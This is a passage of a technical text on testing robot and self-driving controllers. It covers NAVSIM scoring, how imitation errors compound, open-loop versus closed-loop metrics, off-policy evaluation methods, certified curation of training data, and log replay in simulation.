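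The NAVSIM benchmark checks the consequences of a path instead of its distance from the log. The controller sees the recorded sensor data up to one moment and proposes a path. A simulated car follows the path for four seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, a paper on a driving planner of that name, list the scoring rules:

| Component | Value |
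|---|---|
| Collision | 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Road area | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision | 0 if it ever falls below 1 second, otherwise 1 |
| Comfort | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds a limit, otherwise 1 |
| Progress | Distance along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover, from 0 to 1 |

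The total is:

collision × road area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

A path that passes every check and has a progress value of 0.8 scores 11/12, or about 92 on the usual 100-point scale. The score is 0 if even one corner of the car leaves the road.

This is still an open-loop test, because the controller proposes one path and gets no input from where that path leads. The other traffic doesn't react either. If the car cuts in sharply, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded speed, whereas a real driver might brake, or swerve into someone else.

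### How a small error grows

A network trained by imitation tends to make worse errors once it has strayed from the expert's path. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of these errors. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations in the expert's own runs, and let a run last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, also raises the cost of every step that follows. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be at most εT.

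If the controller makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the limit for the warehouse robot's 300-decision run is 0.0001 × 300², or 9 spoiled decisions. For a run twice as long, the limit is 36.

Suppose instead that version B has a 1% chance at each decision of entering a situation unlike its training data. The chance of avoiding this for a whole run of 300 decisions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 95% of runs would include at least one such situation. If a single wrong command caused each departure from the training data, the open-loop comparison could still show 99% agreement. The εT² limit would be 900 spoiled decisions, which is more than a run contains, so it would not rule out any outcome.

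Both calculations make pessimistic assumptions about recovery. The 95% figure also assumes that the chance is the same at every decision, regardless of what happened before. If B had a 20% chance of returning to familiar situations at each later decision, it would spend only about 5% of its time in unfamiliar ones. Nearly every run would still include a departure, but a departure is not itself an accident. However, the developer cannot estimate the chance of recovery from an open-loop comparison.

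The pattern of errors also matters, because two controllers with the same action error can steer the robot along different paths. If a controller alternates between pointing the robot 1° too far left and 1° too far right, the robot will wobble along the aisle. If it always points the robot 1° too far left and doesn't correct the drift, the robot will be 42 cm off course after 24 metres.

### Prediction error and driving quality

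In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA driving simulator, measured each network's error on recorded driving, and then had it attempt 25 trips while the expert software controlled the throttle and brake.

A correlation coefficient is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 or −1 when their relation is exactly linear. In an unfamiliar town, after the half of the results with the worst prediction errors was discarded, the correlation between squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. The magnitude was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.64 for the share of moments at which the error was at least a tenth of the logged steering angle. Adding up errors over successive moments, which should expose a steady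 bias, did not strengthen the correlation further.

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras that faced 30° to either side, the correlation for squared error rose to 0.77. A sideways image resembles the forward view from a car that has turned off course, so these recordings test some of the recovery that ordinary logs leave out. Disturbing the expert's steering during recording also helped, though Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues warn in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) that this may be too dangerous on real roads. A developer testing in a warehouse could do it at walking pace in an empty aisle.

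Two of the networks had similar average prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large steering error in a turn, which did not show in its average error.

Codevilla and colleagues also checked, in 12 small comparisons, whether the network with the lowest error was the best driver. It was in 6 of them when error was measured by squared error, and in 10 with the tenth-of-the-angle measure. That difference is less reliable than it looks, because in one comparison the "best" driver completed only 2 of its 25 trips and the runners-up completed 1.

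These correlations do not carry over to harder tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 variants of a newer driving network on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. It used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The tenth-of-the-angle measure had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. Another 2018 measure, which checks only whether the network steers left, right or straight on as the expert did, had a correlation of 0.22 with the score, compared with 0.65 with trip success in the earlier study.

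Aich and colleagues' own measure gives errors more weight where the network is unsure. To estimate this uncertainty, they run the network several times with random parts switched off and see how much its outputs vary. The measure reached 0.69, or 0.80 when they compared several separately trained networks instead. But it combines several errors using weights that the researchers optimised, so it should be tested on networks that weren't used to set those weights. On longer routes with a small physical car, plain action error tracked the driving score better than this measure did.

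### Better agreement and worse driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that the planners that agreed best with the log often drove worst. They ran each planner through 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score rewards closeness to the human driver's path over eight seconds. All scores run from 0 to 100.

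| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM: a rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open: a small learned network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed: IDM with several candidate paths | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open receives the centerline of its route and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other road users. It still had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested. In one scenario it predicted the human driver's lane correctly, but once it controlled the car, its errors accumulated until it left the road. IDM lost points for choosing a different lane from the human, but it stayed on the road throughout.

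The hybrid's learned part changes only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead, while the simulated car steers by the first two seconds of the plan. Adding the learned part therefore doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the simulator's reactive traffic follows a rule similar to IDM's, which may favour IDM. This can't explain all of IDM's lead over PDM-Open, because IDM also beat it by 26 points in replayed traffic.

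### Does the NAVSIM score do better?

NAVSIM's designers wanted its score to track closed-loop driving more closely. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for driving systems with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. They found eight with complete figures and compared their rankings on the two tests using rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

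The total NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, compared with 0.83 for the progress component and 0.45 for the collision component. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score for seven systems with a published displacement error, but the figures they print give about −0.14. Both correlations are too weak to distinguish from chance.

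With only eight systems, a rough 95% interval for the total score's correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The total score therefore probably separates good systems from poor ones, but the strength of the relation is uncertain. For the collision component, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. Removing one system, SafeDrive, raises it from 0.45 to about 0.67. The eight collision scores all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so small differences determine the ranking. The driving score of a single system can vary by about 5 points between runs, and the eight systems have different sensors, networks and training data.

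SafeDrive had the best collision score and the third-best NAVSIM total, but ranked fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower closed-loop rank to penalties for slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, they used a version of the Bench2Drive rules in which slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed.

A more basic problem for a safety case is that the driving score rewards finishing the route as well as avoiding infractions. Its correlation with the collision component or with the total therefore does not show how well either one predicts collisions. To find out, a developer would have to compare the open-loop collision scores with closed-loop collision counts.

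A developer usually has to choose between versions of one controller rather than between eight different designs. Guo and colleagues came closer to this situation by comparing 20 saved versions of their iPad planner from different points in its training. The total and progress scores again rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively with it, so versions that looked safer against recorded traffic tended to do worse in Bench2Drive. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because recorded traffic cannot react. The comfort score also correlated negatively, probably because many Bench2Drive routes contain hazards that call for hard braking.

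The result comes without margins of error, and 20 versions of one planner may differ very little. It gives developers a reason to check even the direction of the relation on their own controller before relying on a collision score.

### Training for the score

A score is weaker evidence once the developer has used it to shape the controller, even if only to choose between versions. If 20 versions are equally good and chance moves each one's validation score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be nearly 1.9 points too high. Scoring the chosen version on a fresh set of runs corrects this, provided the developer uses that set only once.

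Fresh runs don't help if the measure has gaps that training exploits. Developers now often use the NAVSIM score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the score and then checked whether planners had come to exploit them.

The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to the direction of travel. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were alike in the other scored respects, but one path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean difference in score was about 0.002 points out of 100. A path's jaggedness also barely affects the score, because the simulated car smooths it out. When the researchers removed over 70% of the zigzag from one planner's paths, the average score changed by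 less than 1 point.

They then compared five planners before and after optimisation. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, and the fifth, TOAD, searches for a higher-scoring path as it drives. The first two columns of figures come from the ordinary NAVSIM test. The last two come from closed-loop tests, in which the planners drove for four seconds through each of 288 difficult scenes and made a new plan every half second. In one version, a simulated car tracked each plan as well as it could, and in the other it moved exactly as planned. All the figures are on a 100-point scale.

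| Planner | NAVSIM score | Lane keeping | Closed loop, plan tracked | Closed loop, plan followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
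| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 84.9 → 84.0 | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Lane keeping, which the original score omits, got worse in four of the five planners. For three planners, the gain in closed-loop driving became a large loss when the car followed the plan exactly. When the car tracked the plan, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 before training to 27 after it, but when the car followed the plan exactly, the number rose from 26 to 111. Its individual plans usually predicted slowing down, but each new plan set a higher speed than the last.

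NoRD improved on every figure in the table, so optimising for a score does not always make a planner worse. It also started from the lowest score and had the most room for genuine improvement. What the other planners learned depended partly on how the simulated car carried out their plans. If the warehouse developer trains version B against a score and then replaces the software that drives the wheels, the gain may disappear even though the network hasn't changed. NAVSIM's newer score adds direction and lane keeping, which the older one left out, but a developer who trains on it needs to check for other omissions.

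### Robot arms

All these correlations come from driving, so the maker of a robot arm cannot assume they apply. An arm's success often depends on a few moments of contact. A gripper that is 1 cm off target on the way to a cup has time to correct, but the same error as the fingers close may knock the cup over. Because the fingers close in only a few moments of each demonstration, errors at those moments have little effect on the average over the whole run.

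The developer can report the error around each contact separately. To use error on held-out demonstrations as evidence of success, the developer should also save several versions of the controller during training, run each on the physical arm, and compare the ranking by error with the ranking by completed tasks. This comparison takes many physical trials, and its result applies only to similar tasks and similar versions.

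### What the comparison can support

The main arguments for open-loop tests are practical. Wang and colleagues note that a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours for each model and gives different results from run to run, while an open-loop test is much faster and almost perfectly repeatable. Open-loop error can also be closely related to driving quality under some conditions. They cite a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as the researchers added data and computing power within one family of networks. The curve did not hold across different families.

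Because the comparison is repeatable, it is good at catching regressions, which are faults introduced by changing something that used to work. If somebody swaps left and right in the code or feeds the camera image in upside down, the action error will rise sharply, and the developer finds out before the robot moves. The comparison also helps developers find decisions to review. If B's speed command differs from A's by more than 0.1 m/s in 0.1% of the log, people can review the recordings around those 3,000 decisions, some of which will be improvements.

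In a safety case, the result can support a claim such as "on the recorded inputs, version B's speed command is within 0.1 m/s of version A's in all but 3,000 decisions, and reviewers found each exception acceptable". Because this claim covers only B's outputs on A's inputs, showing that version B drives safely also requires closed-loop evidence.

The comparison is stronger as evidence against a release than for one. If the recorded scan shows a person half a metre ahead and B commands full speed, the developer can tell without a simulation that B is not ready.

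## Estimating a new controller's results from an old controller's log

An open-loop comparison shows how version B's commands differ from version A's, but not what results B's commands would have led to. Statistical methods called off-policy evaluation estimate those results from the outcomes in A's log. The oldest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the logged runs that B would produce more often than A did, and less weight to the others.

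### Reweighting the log

Suppose first that each run of the warehouse robot involves a single choice, to pass a worker closely or widely. Version A passed closely in 2,000 of its 10,000 runs, with 3 contacts, and widely in the other 8,000, with 1 contact. Version B would pass closely 40% of the time instead of 20%, so each close run gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each wide run gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The estimate for B is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0.75)/10,000, or 6.75 contacts in 10,000 runs, compared with A's 4.

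Real runs contain 300 decisions. Let A(a | o) be the probability that version A issues command a after observation o, and B(a | o) the same for version B. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its decisions:

w = B(a₀ | o₀)/A(a₀ | o₀) × B(a₁ | o₁)/A(a₁ | o₁) × … × B(a₂₉₉ | o₂₉₉)/A(a₂₉₉ | o₂₉₉)

The estimated contact rate of B from n logged runs is (1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is 1 if run i included a contact and 0 otherwise.

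This works because only some of the probabilities in a run depend on the controller. The probability of a whole run τ is the probability of its starting situation, times the probability of each command, times the probability of whatever the floor, the wheels and the workers did next. When the analyst divides the run's probability under B by its probability under A, everything except the commands cancels, which leaves w. The expected value of w × h over A's runs is therefore

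Σ P_A(τ) × [P_B(τ)/P_A(τ)] × h(τ) = Σ P_B(τ) × h(τ)

and the right-hand side is B's contact rate. The analyst needs no model of the warehouse. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many logs. A single log can still give an answer that is far off.

### Known probabilities and coverage of actions

The cancellation requires both versions to run on the same machine in the same surroundings, so it fails if version B comes with new brakes. The analyst also needs the probability that A assigned to each logged command. Robot datasets rarely contain these probabilities, according to *RoboFQE*, and estimating them afterwards is risky because the errors multiply over the run. If every estimate is 1% too low, the weight of a 300-decision run is about 20 times too high.

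The other condition is coverage, which means that A must have had some chance of issuing every command that B might issue. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that otherwise, runs that only B could produce are missing from the sum and so count as zero. This makes B look worse than it is if the outcome is a reward, but safer than it is if the outcome is a contact, because every missing run then counts as a run without contact. The developer can reverse the error by scoring a run 1 if it had no contact and 0 if it had one.

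The average of the weights can reveal poor coverage. With full coverage, the weights average 1 in the long run. If they average 0.6, either A could not have produced 40% of B's runs or the log is too small to contain them. Even with full coverage, the log may contain too few examples of some commands to be useful. If A issues a command once in a million decisions, the warehouse log contains about three examples of it.

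### How a few runs decide the answer

If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 300 decisions, the weight is 1.1³⁰⁰, or about 2.6 trillion. If it is 0.9 throughout, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Most runs mix high and low ratios, but the weights still spread out quickly.

The effective sample size measures this spread. It is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single run has all the weight. For a large log it is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that each decision is between two commands and that A picks each of them half the time:

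| How often B picks the first command | Average squared weight | Effective runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 52% | 1.6 | about 6,200 |
| 55% | 20 | about 500 |
| 60% | 129,000 | fewer than 1 |

At 55%, the heaviest 100 runs carry over a quarter of the total weight. At 60%, half of the expected weight belongs to runs so unusual for A that the log would contain about three of them. A typical run has a weight of 0.002, so if all 4 contacts happened in typical runs, the estimate for B would be about one contact in a million runs. If one of them instead happened in a run with a weight of 420, the estimate would be one contact in 24 runs.

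The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high. The formula never gives less than 1, and if the log contains none of the runs that would have large weights, the remaining weights look fairly even.

### Controllers that do not vary their commands

Many learned controllers always issue the same command after the same observation. If version A does this, it tried only one command in each situation, and coverage fails wherever B would do something else. If B does this and the command is a steering angle, B's angle will almost never exactly equal the logged one. B's probability for the logged command is then zero, so practically every run has zero weight. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) consider importance sampling not well defined for such controllers in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*. They also note that keeping only the decisions where B's command matches the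 logged one may leave too few to analyze.

Random variation in the commands solves this problem in principle. Suppose both versions vary their steering randomly with a standard deviation of 1°, and B aims 0.1° further left than A. The average squared weight over 300 decisions is then exp(300 × 0.1²), or about 20, so the 10,000 runs are worth about 500. If B aims 0.2° further left, the average is about 163,000 and the log is worth less than one run.

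Steering randomly near people is hazardous. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes how a website can make the most informative random choices without losing too much performance. In the paper's example, the site currently picks three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and must keep at least 80% of its current expected reward. The common practice of mixing in uniformly random choices raises the rarest action to 20.5%. The paper's method, which gives the freed probability to the rarest actions first, raises it to 26%. This matters because the estimation error depends on the probability of the least likely action. The limit applies to average reward, which is reasonable for clicks, but a robot that does well on average can still injure someone with one random command.

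Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, design a logging controller that gives more precise estimates than running the new controller itself. They limit its expected safety cost to a chosen multiple of the new controller's. This is circular for a release decision, because the limit depends on the new controller's safety cost, which the developer is trying to find out.

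A simpler option for the warehouse is to randomise one harmless choice per run, such as passing a pallet on the left or the right, and record the probability. If B differs from A only in that choice, each weight is a single ratio, and it cannot exceed 2 when A took both options with equal probability. But the developer has to think of the choice in advance, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* points out that a company may not know which candidates it will later evaluate when it collects the data.

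### Shorter products and no products

A command cannot affect a contact that has already happened, so per-decision importance sampling multiplies only the ratios up to each outcome. If a contact occurs at the 30th decision, its weight is the product of 30 ratios instead of 300, and in the 60% example the average squared weight falls from 129,000 to about 3. The method hardly helps for a contact near the end of a run. It requires the same conditions as before, and the log must also show when each outcome occurred.

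Marginalised weights avoid the product. The analyst weights each logged decision by how often B would be in that situation and issue that command, relative to how often A would, whatever came before. Software has to estimate this ratio because it depends on which situations B would reach, which the log doesn't show. The method therefore also assumes that the recorded situation contains everything relevant to what happens next and that the software can represent the true ratio. *RoboFQE* notes that researchers have not validated this estimation for camera images.

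### Fitted Q evaluation

In fitted Q evaluation, a network learns to predict outcomes under B from A's log. Let Q(o, a) be the expected number of contacts from now on if the robot issues command a after observation o and then follows version B. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a network that makes arbitrary predictions of Q.
2. Take each logged step, in which command a led from observation o to observation o′, and compute the command that B would issue at o′. The target for Q(o, a) is any contact at this step plus the network's current prediction for B's command at o′. At the last step of a run there is no prediction to add.
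3. Train the network to match the targets, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.
4. Average the predictions for B's first command over the starting situations in the log.

Each repetition carries information about contacts back one more step. The method doesn't need A's probabilities, and it works when B always issues the same command. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) found methods of this kind among the most accurate on simulated control tasks.

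Step 2 is the weak point. Suppose A always slowed down at a blind corner and B does not. No logged step shows a fast robot meeting a worker there, so the network's prediction for B's command is a guess, and the repetitions carry that guess into the predictions for every earlier step. The analyst also has to assume that the observation is enough to predict what happens next. A single camera image, for example, does not show whether a worker is walking or standing still.

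*RoboFQE* adapts the method to camera images with a large pretrained vision network. It was tested on a small SO-101 arm that stacks coloured blocks, with a log of 150 demonstrations by human operators and 100 runs of another controller. The test estimated the success rates of three controllers that had contributed nothing to the log. Their true rates were 33%, 58.5% and 81%, and the estimates were off by 7.5% of the true value on average. Methods that generate video of what would happen were off by 10% to 25%. On the CALVIN benchmark, the estimate was 3.61 completed tasks per chain, while the true average was 4.32. The error grew along the chain because situations that follow several successes were rarer in the log.

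A result like this can help a developer choose between controllers for stacking blocks, but the same relative error in the share of contact-free warehouse runs would be nearly 190 times A's contact rate. Labeling errors cause a similar problem. On the real arm, an automatic detector judged whether each run had succeeded and was right 83.3% of the time. After further training on simulated tasks, it reached 97.4% there. Even at 97.4% accuracy, about 260 of the warehouse robot's 10,000 runs would be mislabeled, compared with 4 real contacts.

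### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them. In the earlier example of a single choice between close and wide passes, a model might predict contacts in 0.1% of close passes and 0.02% of wide ones. For version B, which makes 40% close passes, that gives a predicted contact rate of 0.052%. At those rates, the log would have 2 contacts in its 2,000 close runs and 1.6 in its 8,000 wide runs, but it has 3 and 1. The weighted errors add up to (1 × 2) + (−0.6 × 0.75) = 1.55 contacts in 10,000 runs, or 0.0155%. Adding this to the prediction gives 0.0675%, the same as the importance-sampling estimate.

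*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. The estimate is unbiased when the weights are correct, even if the model is poor, and wrong weights do little harm when the model is correct, because its errors average out to zero. A good model also leaves only small errors to reweight, so runs with large weights have less influence on the estimate. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines a model with marginalised weights in the same way.

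A doubly robust estimate can be unreliable when the model and the weights are both wrong. Both are likely to be wrong for a command that the old controller never issued, because the log contains no outcomes of that command to correct the model's prediction.

### From an estimate to a release test

Thomas and colleagues compute a lower bound on a new controller's average result, at a confidence level the user chooses. Each run's outcome must lie between 0 and 1, where higher is better. A useful bound is difficult to obtain because the weighted outcomes have an enormous range. In one test they used 100,000 runs of a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with only 20 decisions per run. A weighted outcome could in theory have reached about 2.5 billion, although the largest in the data was 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends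 on the possible range, gave a 95% confidence lower bound of −5,831,000 on the car's average result, which is useless because the average cannot be negative.

Their solution is to cap every weighted outcome at some value c. Cutting off the highest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one. With n runs, an average capped outcome Ȳ, a variance V of the capped outcomes and an allowed error probability δ, the bound is

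Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n)

They choose the cap c with a twentieth of the runs and compute the bound with the rest, because the cap must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. For the car, the bound rose to 0.154.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the follow-up by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turns this into a release rule. The user sets a minimum performance and a value of δ, and the algorithm returns a controller below that minimum with probability at most δ. The warehouse developer might require at least 99.96% of runs to be free of contacts, as with version A, and set δ at 5%.

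Version B could not pass this test with the existing log. Even if B were identical to A, so that every weight was 1, the formula would show only that at least 99.82% of runs are free of contacts, or up to 18 contacts in 10,000 runs. If B picked the first command 55% of the time, as in the table, the bound would be roughly 84%. That is far too weak to support a release, though it is not evidence that B is worse than A.

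Estimates improve slowly as the log grows. In a marketing simulation with 20 decisions per run, a new policy earned 0.086 clicks per run and the old one earned 0.0765. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The warehouse robot would take almost 17,000 hours to complete that many runs, and each run would contain 15 times as many decisions as one in the simulation. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the method needs too much data to be used where data is scarce, as in robotics.

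Other researchers have obtained tighter bounds by assuming more. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a bound for fitted Q evaluation that an analyst can compute from the log, provided the true Q is a weighted sum of chosen features. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) improves on Thomas and colleagues' bound but assumes that the true Q belongs to a chosen family of functions and that runs are infinitely long. A developer can't confirm the assumption about Q from the log alone, and would have to defend it separately in the safety case.

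Even a bound that passes limits only the average harm over runs like those in the log, not the harm in any one run, and it no longer applies if the workers change their routes. The 5% chance of error also applies to a single test, so a developer who tries 20 candidates on the same log and releases whichever passes has a much higher chance of being wrong, unless each candidate has to pass at 0.25%.

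### Ranking robot controllers

Irpan and colleagues took on the easier task of ranking controllers for a robot arm that grasps objects from a bin. Each controller contains its own Q, a network that scores possible commands, and issues the command with the highest score. Every command in a successful logged run must have left success possible, so a good controller's Q should score those commands highly. They therefore rank controllers by Q's average score over the steps of successful runs minus its average over all logged steps. This method requires neither weights nor a model of the arm.

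They applied it to 15 controllers using 4,000 logged grasps, of which 40% succeeded, and measured the controllers' real success rates over 714 attempts with other objects. These rates ranged from 17% to 91%. The measure had a rank correlation of 0.94 with these rates and explained 91% of their variation. Another measure explained 74% of the variation in simulation but only 12% on the real arm, which is a reason to distrust any such measure until it has been checked on hardware.

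The method depends on what Irpan and colleagues call a strong assumption, that errors in the logged situations are a good guide to errors in the situations the new controller will reach. It also weakens when outcomes depend more on chance, as they do around people in a warehouse. In the video game Pong, the share of variation explained fell from 36% to 16% when the game repeated the controller's previous move, instead of making its new one, a quarter of the time.

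A ranking does not show whether even the best candidate is safe enough. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a developer may still need an absolute measure to judge how dangerous deployment would be. The results on physical arms don't support the general claim in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that off-policy evaluation provides robust assessments without real-world testing.

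### Certified Safety Curation

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) offers a more recent guarantee, which concerns the data used to train a controller. The method starts from a log that mixes safe and unsafe runs. A network learns from comparisons of short clips which situations look safer, then scores every run. A labeller judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded its safety budget, for example by spending too long in hazardous areas. A statistical test on these labels determines how far down the ranking the selection can go, beginning with the top 15%. The developer then trains a controller to copy the selected runs.

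In the main experiments, the method had at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs were unsafe. If even the top 15% does not pass, the method issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead. The trained controllers stayed within budget on average on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but only 4 of the selections received a certificate.

Haroon and Fleming state that their certificate does not cover the trained controller. On a task called Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, below the limit of 25%, although the selection had no certificate. The controller trained on those runs had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even a controller trained to copy only runs within budget had a cost of 37. In a safety case, the certificate could support a claim about the training data, but a claim about the controller would need its own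 tests.

The 25% limit is also much too loose for injuries, and 200 labels are too few to tighten it much. About 30 of the labelled runs fall in the top 15%, and even if all 30 are safe, the test cannot rule out an unsafe share of 7%. When Haroon and Fleming tried a limit of 5%, no task received a certificate. Their labels came from the simulators' cost functions, so they have not yet tested the method with human judges.

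### Harms that are not in the log

Suppose none of the 4 contacts injured anyone. If hᵢ now stands for an injury, it is 0 in every run, so the estimate (1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ is 0 whatever the weights. It would be 0 even for a version B that takes blind corners at full speed. Resampling the log gives a margin of error of 0, because every resample also gives an estimate of 0. In fitted Q evaluation, a network that predicts no injuries anywhere fits the data perfectly. A doubly robust estimator can give a nonzero injury rate only if its model predicts injuries, and the log then pulls the estimate towards zero.

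A lower bound on the share of injury-free runs avoids this mistake because it stays below 100% even when the log contains no injuries. But it is equally uninformative about which controllers are dangerous. With the weights in the 55% example, the bound would still be roughly 84%, so the log could not rule out B injuring someone in 16% of its runs.

The developer can instead estimate something more common than injuries, such as how often the time to collision falls below 1 second. The estimate may be usable if the log contains a few hundred such moments and version B differs only slightly from A. A sharp increase would then be a good reason to hold back the release. To draw a conclusion about injuries, the developer also has to assume that a near miss is as likely to end in injury under B as under A, which is probably wrong if B brakes later.

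## Replaying logs in simulation

Log replay is a closed-loop test in which the developer rebuilds a recorded situation in a simulator and lets version B act in it. It can produce a kind of accident that version A never had, which reweighting a log cannot do.

### From a recording to a simulated run

Suppose version A touched a worker at a blind corner and the developer wants to know what version B would have done. The replay has five steps:

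1. Reconstruct the scene. Engineers place the shelves, the floor and the people where the log puts them.
2. Put version B in charge. At a chosen moment the simulated robot has A's recorded position and speed, and B issues every command from then on.
3. Choose how the worker behaves. He either repeats his recorded movements or reacts to the robot.
4. Simulate the physics and the sensors. At each step a program calculates where the robot moves and what its sensors would read from there, and B receives those readings.
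5. Score the outcome, for instance by contact, speed at impact or closest distance.

The first step can leave people out, because the log contains only what A's sensors detected. A second worker hidden from A behind a pallet will be missing, although B might have met him. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by recording traffic with cameras mounted high above 15 intersections in Beijing. They tracked the road users in 100 hours of video, selected 800 scenes, built digital copies of the intersections and replaced one recorded vehicle in each scene with the controller under test.

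The result also depends on when B takes control. If B takes control half a second before the contact, it starts at A's speed and can do little to prevent the contact. If it takes control ten seconds before, it may reach the corner after the worker has gone. The developer should therefore set a rule for the starting moment before seeing any results.

Camera images are also a problem because the log shows the scene only from A's path. Software can build a three-dimensional model from the recorded images and render it from new positions, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) notes that such reconstructions are limited by the data captured. *RECAST* (2026) tested one driving planner in the same scenes several times, changing only the method of rendering the other vehicle, and the planner's collision results changed. A developer who sees a crash in such a simulation therefore can't immediately tell whether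 the planner or the rendering caused it. An alternative is to generate the sensor data. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has shown a simulation that follows a real event at first and then continues with camera and lidar images from a generative model.

The scoring can also be wrong. Simulators usually count a collision when the outlines of two vehicles overlap. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) found a collision rate of 3.5% in its real driving logs by this test, only because the recorded outlines overlapped.

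### People who repeat their movements and people who react

Non-reactive agents are simulated road users that repeat their recorded movements, while reactive agents respond to the machine under test. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a misleading result from non-reactive agents. An automated car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. Its human operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In a replay without the takeover, the automated car keeps slowing and the car behind, repeating its recorded movements, hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

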